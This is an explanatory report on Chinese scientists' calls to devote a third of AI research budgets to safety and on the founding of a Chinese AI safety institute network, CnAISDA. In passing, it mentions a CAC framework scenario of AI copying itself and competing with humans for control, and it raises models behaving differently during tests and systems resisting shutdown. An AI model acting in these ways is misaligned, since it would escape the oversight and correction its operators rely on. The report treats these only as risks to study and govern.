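# Chinese scientists' calls for AI safety funding and a national AI safety institute

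## Safety institutes, Chinese research funding and the people who made the calls

Since October 2023 several of China's best-known AI scientists have signed public statements asking companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Some of them also wanted a national AI safety body like the institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. In February 2025 eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a candidate for that role. "AI safety" here means research and practice intended to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Most of the discussion concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The gravest worry is loss of control, when people can no longer correct,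 restrain or switch off an AI system.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body whose job is to study, test or reduce the risks of advanced AI. Its core work is testing, in which staff give a model a set of tasks and see how far it gets, for instance in planning a cyberattack or working out the steps to a chemical or biological weapon. The think tank IAPS, in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three are technical government bodies with a specific mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Such an institute can report that a model is dangerous but cannot stop a company from releasing it. Staff also research better ways to test models, help write technical standards and stay in contact with their counterparts abroad.

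Britain and the United States created new state agencies to serve as AI safety institutes, while the EU and Singapore gave the role to existing institutions, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Canada, France and India set up networks that divide the mandate among several existing organisations, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. CnAISDA is also a network.

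Funding can be harder to trace for a network than for a new agency, which normally has a budget and payroll that outsiders can look up. A network may have neither, because its members go on paying their own staff. Even for the British institute, the best-documented case, the published figures are hard to reconcile. Singer and colleagues put it at £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, while the Centre for Future Generations gives £100 million secured until 2030. The two figures may refer to different funds.

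In November 2024 the institutes' international network held its first meeting, in San Francisco. Its members said they would work together on research, testing and guidance, in a mission statement that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. China was not one of the ten initial members, though some Chinese experts joined individual sessions, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). The original British institute has since been renamed the AI Security Institute, and the original American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

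### The word anquan

Chinese has one word, anquan (安全), for both safety and security. It is the second half of the terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity". DigiChina notes that it is also a loaded term in official language, since Xi Jinping has made balancing security and development one of his core messages.

If a ministry published a budget line for "AI anquan", it would not show how the money was divided. The money could pay for filters that keep a chatbot from discussing Taiwan, for defending a power company's network against intruders, or for research on loss of control. The scientists asked for the research. Some of the network defence might also fit their request, since they also worry about AI-assisted hacking, but the censorship filters would not.

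Chinese officials use the idea in all these ways. In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had issued that March. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions must cover 31 risks, and the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

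Yet the same regulator oversaw a September 2024 framework whose drafters did not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), calls this the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese framework of its kind. The newspaper also reports that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, called for stronger AI security in September 2026. He was concerned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, a concern mostly about network defence.

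Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that official uses of "AI safety" have begun to include international concerns about existential risk. Colville thinks this reading is too hopeful and that political control still comes first. Colville's view better fits the rules that companies must pass before launching a model in 2025, while Sheehan's better fits the frameworks. Neither view helps much in interpreting a budget, because a sum labelled anquan may include much besides AI safety and will leave out any safety research that a university files under another heading.

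### Who pays for AI research

Under China's 2017 national AI plan, ministries, research institutions, local governments and private firms worked on the technology together (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and all of them still provide funding. Four national bodies matter most on the state side. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) oversees large national research programmes. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) gives grants to scientists in universities and institutes. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry and has its own think tanks, two of which belong to CnAISDA. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, has recently become more involved in AI policy. Singer and colleagues think it may be the department that backed CnAISDA, but they could not confirm this.

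Several city and provincial governments also give AI developers "compute vouchers", which subsidise the computing power they rent. A single organisation can get between 1 million and 10 million yuan a year in vouchers, depending on the place, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The state also supports laboratories that do their own research, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

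Much state money comes in forms other than research grants. RAND sorts Chinese technology policy under Xi into five channels and 18 instruments, which include finance and direction of firms as well as ordinary public spending. One instrument is the government guidance fund, which invests state capital in favoured industries. Over two decades, these funds have gathered 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) in committed capital, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, though that total covers many industries besides AI.

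Companies are the other major source of funding. MERICS finds that most Chinese developers of large language models rely primarily on private funding. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) reports that researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected the big technology and telecoms firms to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, some 180 billion more than the year before. This estimate covers all AI investment, so it cannot be used as a figure for research budgets.

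Checking whether the scientists' demand has been met requires knowing the safety share, meaning spending on AI safety divided by all spending on AI research and development. For government spending, even the denominator is missing. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre that advises the US government, tried to estimate what the Chinese state spent on non-defence AI research in 2018 and concluded that no credible estimate was possible. Only the NSFC and the National Key Programmes published enough for the analysts to examine everything they funded, and together they accounted for about 10 percent of the $60 billion that central and local government spent on non-defence research of every kind. These data are old, but the lack of a public figure for safety spending can still reflect limited disclosure, so it does not show that nothing was spent.

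The CAC is more a rule-maker than a funder. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes it as China's main internet and data regulator and the lead author and enforcer of the country's binding rules. It can make companies spend on anquan by requiring them to test and file their models. But it does not run AI policy alone. When Chinese and American officials held a dialogue on AI in 2024, the foreign ministry led a Chinese delegation that also included MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the party's foreign affairs commission. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a joint policy in May 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

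### The people and their access to government

The demand for a third of research spending first appeared on 24 October 2023, in a letter from leading AI researchers that Mukherjee (2023) reported in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries*. Chinese and Western scientists made the same demand a week later at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where they draft and sign joint statements. *Science* published a later version of the letter the following May as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023).

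Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first of these meetings at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the text and the signatories in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the series, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

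Andrew Yao is the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. He heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI at Tsinghua, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research group FAR.AI, also lists him as dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. Yao gives his warnings about AI in China as well as abroad, and in July 2024 he told a large state-backed conference in Shanghai that AI could eliminate humanity if nobody acted.

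Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the London meeting, lists him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. His known posts are in industry and academia, and his access to officials is harder to trace than Yao's.

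Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the MOST advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including the principle that AI should always remain under human control. He probably has the most regular channel for influencing policy of those who made the one-third call.

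Gao Qiqi co-authored the *Science* paper, which lists him at East China University of Political Science and Law. The University of Oxford (2024) counted him among the leading legal scholars and social scientists on the author list. He is the least known abroad of the group, and his standing with officials is unclear.

Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and works on brain-inspired AI and on ethics. He sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy, has served on a UN advisory body on AI, and told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a municipal body that is not a member of CnAISDA, though the two are easy to confuse.

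Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, not a scientist. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. She signed neither the *Science* paper nor the Oxford statement. She matters to the campaign for a Chinese institute because a former vice minister could have influence that a computer scientist might not.

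Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed both texts, Zeng only the Oxford statement, and Xue and Gao only the *Science* paper. Four of the six people work at Tsinghua. The six already had access to the government they were trying to influence. Singer and colleagues explain that Chinese academics often advise the leadership and that university presidents are generally party officials.

Much of what foreigners know about this field comes from Concordia AI, which publishes briefings and a newsletter, AI Safety in China. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* describes it as a Beijing-based consultancy on AI safety. Its founder and chief executive is Brian Tse. Concordia also works in the field it reports on. In April 2025 Concordia AI (2025) apologised for a late issue because it had been busy taking part in the Paris AI summit, and the same issue reported CnAISDA's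 launch there. This involvement gives it information that others lack, but also an interest in Chinese safety work looking active. Its counts are often the only ones available, so they are worth using with that interest in mind.

### Main events, October 2023 to September 2026

The dates of most events up to mid-2025 come from Singer and colleagues and DigiChina, and those of most later events come from The Straits Times and Tsinghua University. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, puts the founding of CnAISDA in June 2025, four months too late. Tsinghua, a founding member, confirms in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) that CnAISDA was founded in February 2025.

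- October 2023: Chinese and Western scientists make the one-third call, in a letter and then in the first IDAIS statement.
- November 2023: Britain and the United States announce safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit, where China signs the joint declaration.
- May 2024: *Science* publishes the paper with the one-third call.
- July 2024: The Communist Party's Third Plenum adopts the goal of a supervision system for AI safety.
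- September 2024: The CAC's framework includes a loss-of-control scenario; Beijing-AISI opens.
- November 2024: The international network of institutes meets without China as a member.
- December 2024: Seventeen Chinese AI companies sign a set of safety commitments.
- February 2025: Eight institutions launch CnAISDA at the Paris summit.
- April 2025: The Politburo holds a study session on AI and its risks.
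- July 2025: IDAIS meets in Shanghai, as *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records.
- September 2025: The CAC releases an expanded framework.
- April 2026: IDAIS meets in London and warns of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.
- May 2026: The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issue their policy on AI agents.
- July 2026: Xi Jinping says in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control; CnAISDA holds a closed-door workshop there the next day.
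- September 2026: Zhang Hongjiang, an investor who signed the Oxford statement, calls global spending on AI security far from adequate, in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026).

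## The call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety

The call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety has three main versions: a preprint of October 2023, the Oxford statement from the end of that month, and the *Science* paper of 20 May 2024, which revises and enlarges the preprint. Scientists repeated the figure at the second IDAIS meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024. The versions all use the same figure but differ on who should pay and for what work.

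### The wording

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, put the demand in a single sentence after a list of unsolved technical problems, and Bengio and colleagues kept most of that sentence in *Science*. The Oxford signatories wrote their own, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published in English and Chinese. The Beijing signatories put a shorter one near the end of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ("R&D" is research and development.)

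| Version | Who should pay | How much | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 | "major tech companies and public funders" | "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" | "ensuring safety and ethical use" |
| Oxford statement, Center for Human-Compatible AI, October 2023 | "leading AI developers" | "one third of their AI R&D" | "AI safety" |
| The same statement, on governments | "government agencies" | "at least the same proportion" | "academic and non-profit AI safety and governance research" |
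| Beijing statement, IDAIS, March 2024 | "AI developers and government funders" | "at least one third of their AI R&D budget" | "safety" |
| *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues, May 2024 | "major tech companies and public funders" | "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" | "addressing the above R&D challenges and ensuring AI safety and ethical use" |

The signatories at Oxford called on companies to spend on safety themselves and on governments to fund safety work at universities and non-profits. Their version of the call is the only one that lists governance research among the things to be funded.

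The *Science* version lists nine research areas for the money, up from five in the preprint. They include working out how a model reaches its answers, testing it for dangerous abilities, checking whether it behaves differently during tests, and defending against AI-assisted attacks. The list also includes reducing bias, so a company could meet this version of the call partly with work that has little to do with loss of control.

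The preprint and the *Science* version both describe the one-third share as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with the number. If everything outside safety is capability research, capabilities still get twice as much as safety. The phrase makes more sense if a good part of the budget goes to neither, for instance to ordinary product engineering. Bengio and colleagues do not say which division they had in mind, and they do not define an AI R&D budget. For a company that trains large models, the size of that budget depends heavily on whether it includes the computing power for training.

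The Chinese text from Oxford is slightly narrower than the English. It calls for developers to spend the third on AI safety *research*, while the English has only "AI safety". The extra word is useful because anquan is a broad term, and a company would have trouble passing off the daily running of its content filters as research.

### Who signed

The *Science* paper had 25 coauthors, four of whom worked at Chinese universities: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue and Gao, who has since moved to Fudan University in Shanghai. All four had also coauthored the preprint. The China-based signatories at Oxford were Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

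The Beijing statement brought in signatories who controlled budgets. According to the list IDAIS publishes, they included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Xue and Zeng also signed, as did Fu Ying, the former vice minister. The statement is only a call, so signing it did not commit either company to spend anything.

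Its main subject was red lines, meaning things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do, such as copying itself without human approval. On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the developer 01.AI. The officials were enthusiastic about the statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account on FAR.AI's website. Their reported enthusiasm concerned the red lines and international cooperation, and it is unknown whether anyone at the meeting discussed spending a third of AI research budgets on safety.

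### The case for a minimum

The argument begins with the claim that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety work. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2024 that each year, investment in training the best models was tripling, AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly a tenfold yearly increase in effective training effort. They contrasted this growth with an estimate, absent from the preprint, that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety.

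That estimate counts papers, so it cannot be used as safety's share of spending. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than most safety papers do, so safety's share of spending could be well below 1 percent. It could also be higher than the papers suggest, because companies do not publish all their work on safety or capabilities. The claim that safety lags is easier to defend than a specific figure. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* (2026), Bengio said that efforts to reduce the risks were still lagging, though a new report with contributions from 100 experts found that industry commitments to safety had expanded over the previous year.

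Bengio and colleagues also argue that safety problems take a long time to solve. More computing power and a bigger model will usually raise capabilities but, in their view, will not make a system safe. Developers train a system by rewarding what they can measure, and the system may learn to score well without doing what they intended. Some kinds of reliability improve as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse. Progress may depend on breakthroughs that nobody can schedule, and Bengio and colleagues admit they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. They conclude that it is better to start too early than too late.

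The strength of this argument depends on whether early research stays useful. If most safety problems went away as models improved, or if methods developed on today's models failed on the next kind of model, much of the early money would be wasted. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt the first possibility but say little about the second, which seems more serious given how much models have changed since 2023.

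The third claim is that companies spend too little on safety because other people bear much of the harm. In their preprint, Bengio and colleagues compare these companies to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs. The Oxford signatories called AI safety a global public good. A method for keeping AI under control benefits everyone, including competitors who paid nothing towards it, so no company has reason to fund enough safety research on its own.

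This is truer of some kinds of safety work than others. A company has good commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from inventing facts, because customers notice, but much less reason to fund research on systems that might one day resist being switched off.

All this supports spending more on safety, but it does not justify a fixed share. Governments could correct for underpayment in other ways. Bengio and colleagues propose several in the same paper, including making developers legally liable for harm they could have foreseen and requiring them to show that a system's risks are acceptable. One advantage of a minimum share is that a company can adopt it without waiting for a law. Another is that it does not require agreement on how likely a catastrophe is, a question on which people in the field disagree very widely.

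### What a third would do to a budget

Suppose a laboratory spends 2% of its AI research budget on safety. This figure is only an illustration, taken from the middle of the estimate for papers.

If safety receives 2 percent of a research budget and the total stays the same, raising its share to a third would increase safety spending about 17-fold. Everything else would fall from 98 percent of the budget to 66.7 percent, a cut of 32 percent. Safety spending would have to rise 33-fold at a laboratory that started at 1 percent and 11-fold at one that started at 3 percent, but the cut to the rest would still be close to a third.

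If the laboratory cuts nothing, it has to find new money. Safety spending is a third of the total when it equals half of all other spending. With the other 98 unchanged, safety spending must therefore rise from 2 to 49, about 25 times as much, and the total budget grows from 100 to 147.

A growing budget makes this easier. If the laboratory's total doubles to 200, it can spend 66.7 on safety and still raise its other spending by 36 percent. The Renmin University estimate of Chinese technology firms' AI investment in 2025 implies a rise of nearly 60 percent in one year, more than the 47 percent that would let a laboratory reach a third without cuts. The estimate covers more than research, so it shows only that budgets in the sector can grow this quickly. To reach a third, the firms would also have had to give most of the increase to safety while they were competing to build better models.

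### Objections to a fixed share

Bengio and colleagues offer no calculation for the one-third figure. The sentence in *Science* opens with "Given the stakes" and goes straight to a third. On the budget of 100, a fifth would cut other research by 18 percent instead of 32, and they do not explain why a fifth would be too little. A defender could answer that any minimum has to be some number, and that a fifth and a third are both very large increases from a starting point of 1 to 3 percent. The right share also cannot be derived from the size of the risk, since the paper acknowledges that experts disagree about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. This is a fair answer for a public appeal but would be a poor one for a law, because a company that had to give up a third of its other research could reasonably ask why the required share was not a quarter.

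Relabelling is a more practical problem. A laboratory that spends 2% of its research budget on safety could reach about a third by relabelling another 31% that it already spends on other work. Much ordinary work would qualify under a generous definition, since training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Relabelling would be even easier in China because anquan, the word the scientists used, is so broad. Companies there already have to test their models for political content before launch, and they could count the full cost of that testing as spending on anquan.

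The obvious remedy is to define what counts as safety spending and have an outsider check it. The nine areas in *Science* are a start, though "ethical use" could cover almost anything. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has narrower headings, such as loss-of-control risk assessment and secure infrastructure for evaluations, that an auditor could apply to a list of projects. But the auditor would also need to see company accounts. Bengio and colleagues want outside auditors to have access to frontier models from the start of development, but they propose nothing similar for accounts. Without that access, a company could easily announce that it spends a third on safety, and the claim would be very hard to verify, which makes this the most damaging of the objections.

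The field cannot absorb 17 times as much money in a year without 17 times as many competent people, and rushed grants tend to produce weak research. The scientists seem to have partly anticipated this. In Beijing they asked for visiting-researcher programmes, workshops and conferences to build up the field. In *Science* they suggested that governments could also use prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. Both pay for results, so a funder can offer them before a large workforce exists. Some of the money would also go on computing power, and many people who now work on capabilities have skills that carry over to safety.

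None of the versions has a timetable, though, and one would help. A laboratory that doubled its safety share every year would go from 2 percent to 32 percent in four years. That is fast, but universities and companies could train or retrain people in that time. So the shortage of researchers is a good argument against demanding a third immediately, but a much weaker one against demanding it by a set date.

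The remaining objection is that whoever complies alone falls behind. If one of two equal laboratories raises safety spending to a third of a fixed budget, its rival can outspend it by 47 percent on everything else. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem in their own argument, saying that developers have to choose between building unsafe systems and losing to competitors who take more risks. Countries face this problem too. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2024, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who served on a UN advisory body on AI, described China as a "leading follower" whose regulation needs to foster the technology. A government that sees itself as catching up will not be keen to be the first to divert a third of its research money to safety.

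The scientists addressed all the major companies and public funders together, which partly answers the objection that spending on safety would put a company at a disadvantage. The objection also applies less to public money. When a state pays universities for safety research and they publish it, all of its companies can use the results, so the spending does not weaken any of them against the others. For private budgets, the objection mostly stands. The Beijing signatories wanted countries to make access to their markets depend on shared safety standards, which would remove the advantage of ignoring those standards, but they meant this for the red lines and not for spending. If spending a third on safety were voluntary, companies would probably do it only until one of them decided it was falling behind.

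### Ten percent, a third or one to one

Less than seven weeks after the *Science* paper came out, one of its coauthors, Ya-Qin Zhang, gave a much lower figure. At a forum that Concordia AI hosted at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 5 July 2024, he proposed five safety measures. One was to devote 10 percent of AI R&D to "safety/security issues", in the wording of Concordia AI's (2024) English summary. The double term suggests the broad sense of anquan, in which case the 10 percent would have to cover more kinds of work than the one-third.

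On the budget of 100, Zhang's figure would multiply safety spending by five and cut the rest by only 8 percent. He may have thought this was a realistic first step for an audience from Chinese industry, or he may never have been very attached to a third. Concordia's summary doesn't give a reason. Either way, the difference supports the suspicion that the signatories used a third to signal how much more they wanted, and that nobody had worked it out as a target.

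At the forum, Ji Weidong, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University professor who had signed none of the versions, supported investing a third. Xue Lan, who had coauthored the *Science* paper, asked for more investment in safety research but, according to the same summary, gave no figure. CnAISDA has since made a similar request, also without a figure.

The call for a third did reach Chinese readers, however. On 27 May 2024, a week after the *Science* paper, Xue's school published a full translation alongside the English in Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). The translators kept "at least" and the third but left out the puzzling phrase about funding comparable to capabilities. The other institute that Xue directs, which works on international AI governance, posted only the English abstract of Bengio and colleagues, which omits the figure. So the coauthors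 did not hide the demand from a domestic audience. But a translation on a university website is a quiet way to repeat it, and the two Chinese coauthors who spoke at the Shanghai forum, where a deputy secretary-general of the city government gave the opening remarks, did not press for a third.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a principle rather than a spending quota. Its director, Zhou Bowen, calls it the "45-degree law". Capability and safety should improve equally, following the diagonal of a graph with one on each axis. His colleague Wang Yingchun described the ratio as approximately one to one. Zhou also spoke of balancing investment between the two, but Concordia AI reports no figure from him for current safety investment.

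The principle is attractive because it concerns results. A laboratory that spent a third of its budget on useless safety research would satisfy the quota but still fall below the diagonal. The principle also adjusts to events, since there would be less pressure to advance safety if capabilities stopped advancing. Bengio and colleagues favour the same kind of flexibility for regulation, with strict rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows.

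The one-to-one principle is hard to check because capability has many benchmarks but no single unit, and safety is even harder to measure. A developer can therefore always claim that the two are advancing together. If safety is already far behind, matching each new gain in capability preserves the gap, so the laboratory would first need a period in which safety advanced faster. As a spending rule, the principle would be stricter than the scientists' own demand, because safety would get half the budget instead of a third. On the budget of 100, that means 25 times as much for safety and a 49 percent cut to everything else. Zhou and Wang probably did not mean it that way. The principle is easier for a laboratory or a ministry to endorse than a quota, probably largely because it commits nobody to a particular sum.

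### Funding demands after the *Science* paper

The next IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), omitted the one-third figure. Scientists including Yao, Xue and Zeng signed it in Venice in September 2024. It called for states, philanthropists, companies and experts to set up international funds for independent research on safety and verification, meaning ways to check whether a developer or another state is telling the truth about its AI. The funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI R&D. The signatories also wanted states to give AI safety institutes sufficient resources, but they didn't specify an amount. The press release, IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), summarized these requests as "more AI Safety funding".

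One advantage of the Venice plan over the earlier call is that companies would pay into an independent fund, so they could not meet the demand by renaming their own projects. But "a significant fraction" is so vague that no one could show that funders had fallen short of it.

Funding received even less attention at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025. IDAIS summarises the meeting's statement as three demands: developers should have to provide assurance that their systems are safe, countries should agree on verifiable red lines, and researchers should develop systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's conference also mentions red lines and safe-by-design research. Neither summary includes a share of spending or an amount.

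The London statement of April 2026 focuses mainly on criminals and other non-state groups using AI for cyberattacks, and almost as much on biological misuse. Tsinghua University's account includes a warning that groups with little technical skill could gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. It lists the priorities as protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on frontier models and building capacity to test them. It does not mention a funding share.

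Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had both backed the one-third figure in 2023, also took part in the Shanghai and London meetings. They may have dropped the figure because it had achieved little, or because statements about deception and cyberattacks needed more specific measures, but the public accounts do not establish the reason. This group of scientists seems to have jointly demanded the one-third share only from October 2023 to May 2024.

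A much larger and more official part of Chinese science took up AI governance on 13 April 2026, when sixteen scientific societies issued a joint initiative. The societies, which include those for computer science, automation, electronics and AI, are all affiliated with the China Association for Science and Technology. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* reports that the societies want human well-being to guide AI research and security to be its baseline requirement. They also asked for equal participation by all countries, more exchange between scientific societies and better public education about AI's risks.

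China Daily adds that the safety requirement is meant to keep the technology under human control, which is close to the language of the IDAIS signatories. The newspaper lists more familiar risks, such as misuse of algorithms, false information, privacy leaks and the manipulation of models. Neither report mentions a budget, a fund or a share of research spending.

In late March, the association and several Chinese scientific groups had announced a boycott of a leading AI conference after its organisers barred certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing an American sanctions list. In the initiative, the societies say they oppose "technological hegemony" and "academic barriers", which is far more pointed than anything the two reports quote on safety.

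## The campaign for a Chinese safety institute and the forms it might have taken

Some of the scientists behind the one-third call also wanted China to have a national AI safety institute, and that request got further than the one-third call did. CnAISDA launched in Paris about eight months after the first public enthusiasm for the idea, in June 2024. In the meantime, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai put themselves forward for the role.

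### The case for an institute

The advocates worried that China would be left out of a new international network of AI safety institutes. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, had led China's delegation to the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Chinese representatives also attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not sign the statement in which other governments promised to build the network. Elmgren and Guest report in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang publicly urged China that July to found its own institute and take part in the network. At Concordia AI's Shanghai forum the same month, Xue Lan said China wanted a place in global discussions of AI safety and would include others in its own initiatives.

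Foreign governments had a practical reason to want a Chinese institute too. Without one, they had to work out which of many Chinese organisations had real influence, and they could easily spend time on the wrong ones. Elmgren and Guest also expected an official institute to have a set procedure for taking questions to senior Party leaders, which would speed up decisions.

The other argument was that Chinese models needed expert testing. At the Shanghai forum, Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said that understanding of the risks of large models remained limited, and he called for more rigorous methods. Wei Kai, who heads AI research at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, argued that independent testers provide a public good and lower the cost of safety for companies. But Concordia AI does not record either man asking for a new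 institute, and both worked for organisations that already tested models. Their remarks support more testing, which existing organisations could also have done.

The Americans might well have left China out of the network even if it had founded an institute in the summer of 2024, which weakens the argument about representation too. Kenya and Australia had no institute that November, yet both received invitations to the network's first meeting in San Francisco, and Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement either. DigiChina thinks the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason China could not formally join. That may be right, but the Kenyan and Australian cases suggest that politics mattered more.

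### From a conference panel to the Third Plenum

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute first drew visible support at the June 2024 conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one of the most prestigious AI conferences in China. Several Chinese speakers on an AI safety panel were enthusiastic about a possible institute when responding to comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher. Singer and colleagues, whose account is the main source for this exchange, do not name or quote the Chinese speakers, so it is hard to tell whether any of them had influence over a government decision.

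On 19 June 2024, while China still had no national safety institute, Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" on X and called it "complementary" to the institutes in other countries. He presented it again at the Shanghai forum in July. Elmgren and Guest were sceptical of it in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, their longer study of October 2024. The network's homepage only linked to work that its listed members had already done, and it had no Chinese version, which is odd for a body meant to organise safety work in China. The network also lacked close ties to the government.

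A month later, from 15 to 18 July, the Communist Party's Central Committee met for the Third Plenum, which is held roughly every five years to set domestic goals. It adopted a resolution that called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". The official English translation used "safety" where some earlier documents had used "security". The Party listed the goal among matters of public safety and national security such as natural disasters, biological security and cybersecurity. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), an accompanying study guide for Party members said that development must not come at the expense of safety.

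The resolution did not specify which risks the system should cover. The official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", which have little to do with losing control of an AI system. A senior official from Jiangsu Province came closer to the scientists' concerns in a follow-up article for the *People's Daily* by calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, published that August, Sheehan (2024) judged that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

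The resolution also did not say who would do the overseeing or mention an institute, though some observers took it as a sign that one was coming. Oversight is a regulator's job, and the British and American institutes were not regulators. The government could have carried out the resolution without founding an institute, by giving the CAC more work or by passing a national AI law.

Rumours of an institute spread over the following months. In September 2024 Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations, and one of his slides named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of an AI safety institute. The name is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA now uses, and it referred to a different network from the one he had announced in June. The Internet Archive first captured a website with the same Chinese name that month, but the site named no people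 or organisations, and CnAISDA later used a different one. So somebody had probably settled on the name and the idea of a network about five months before the Paris launch. In late October and early November, policy experts in Beijing were still saying that China had announced no official institute.

### The bids from Beijing and Shanghai

Shanghai acted first. On 5 July 2024 Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the city government, told the forum that Shanghai was committed to a leading role in AI safety, including the testing of large models. A few days later, at the closing ceremony of the World AI Conference, the city unveiled the Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance centre and a local centre that tests and certifies information security founded it, with support from the city's economic bureau and its branch of the internet regulator.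 The new laboratory was to study safety standards, develop technical tools for governance and serve the AI industry. As of January 2025, Concordia AI had seen no news of activity there.

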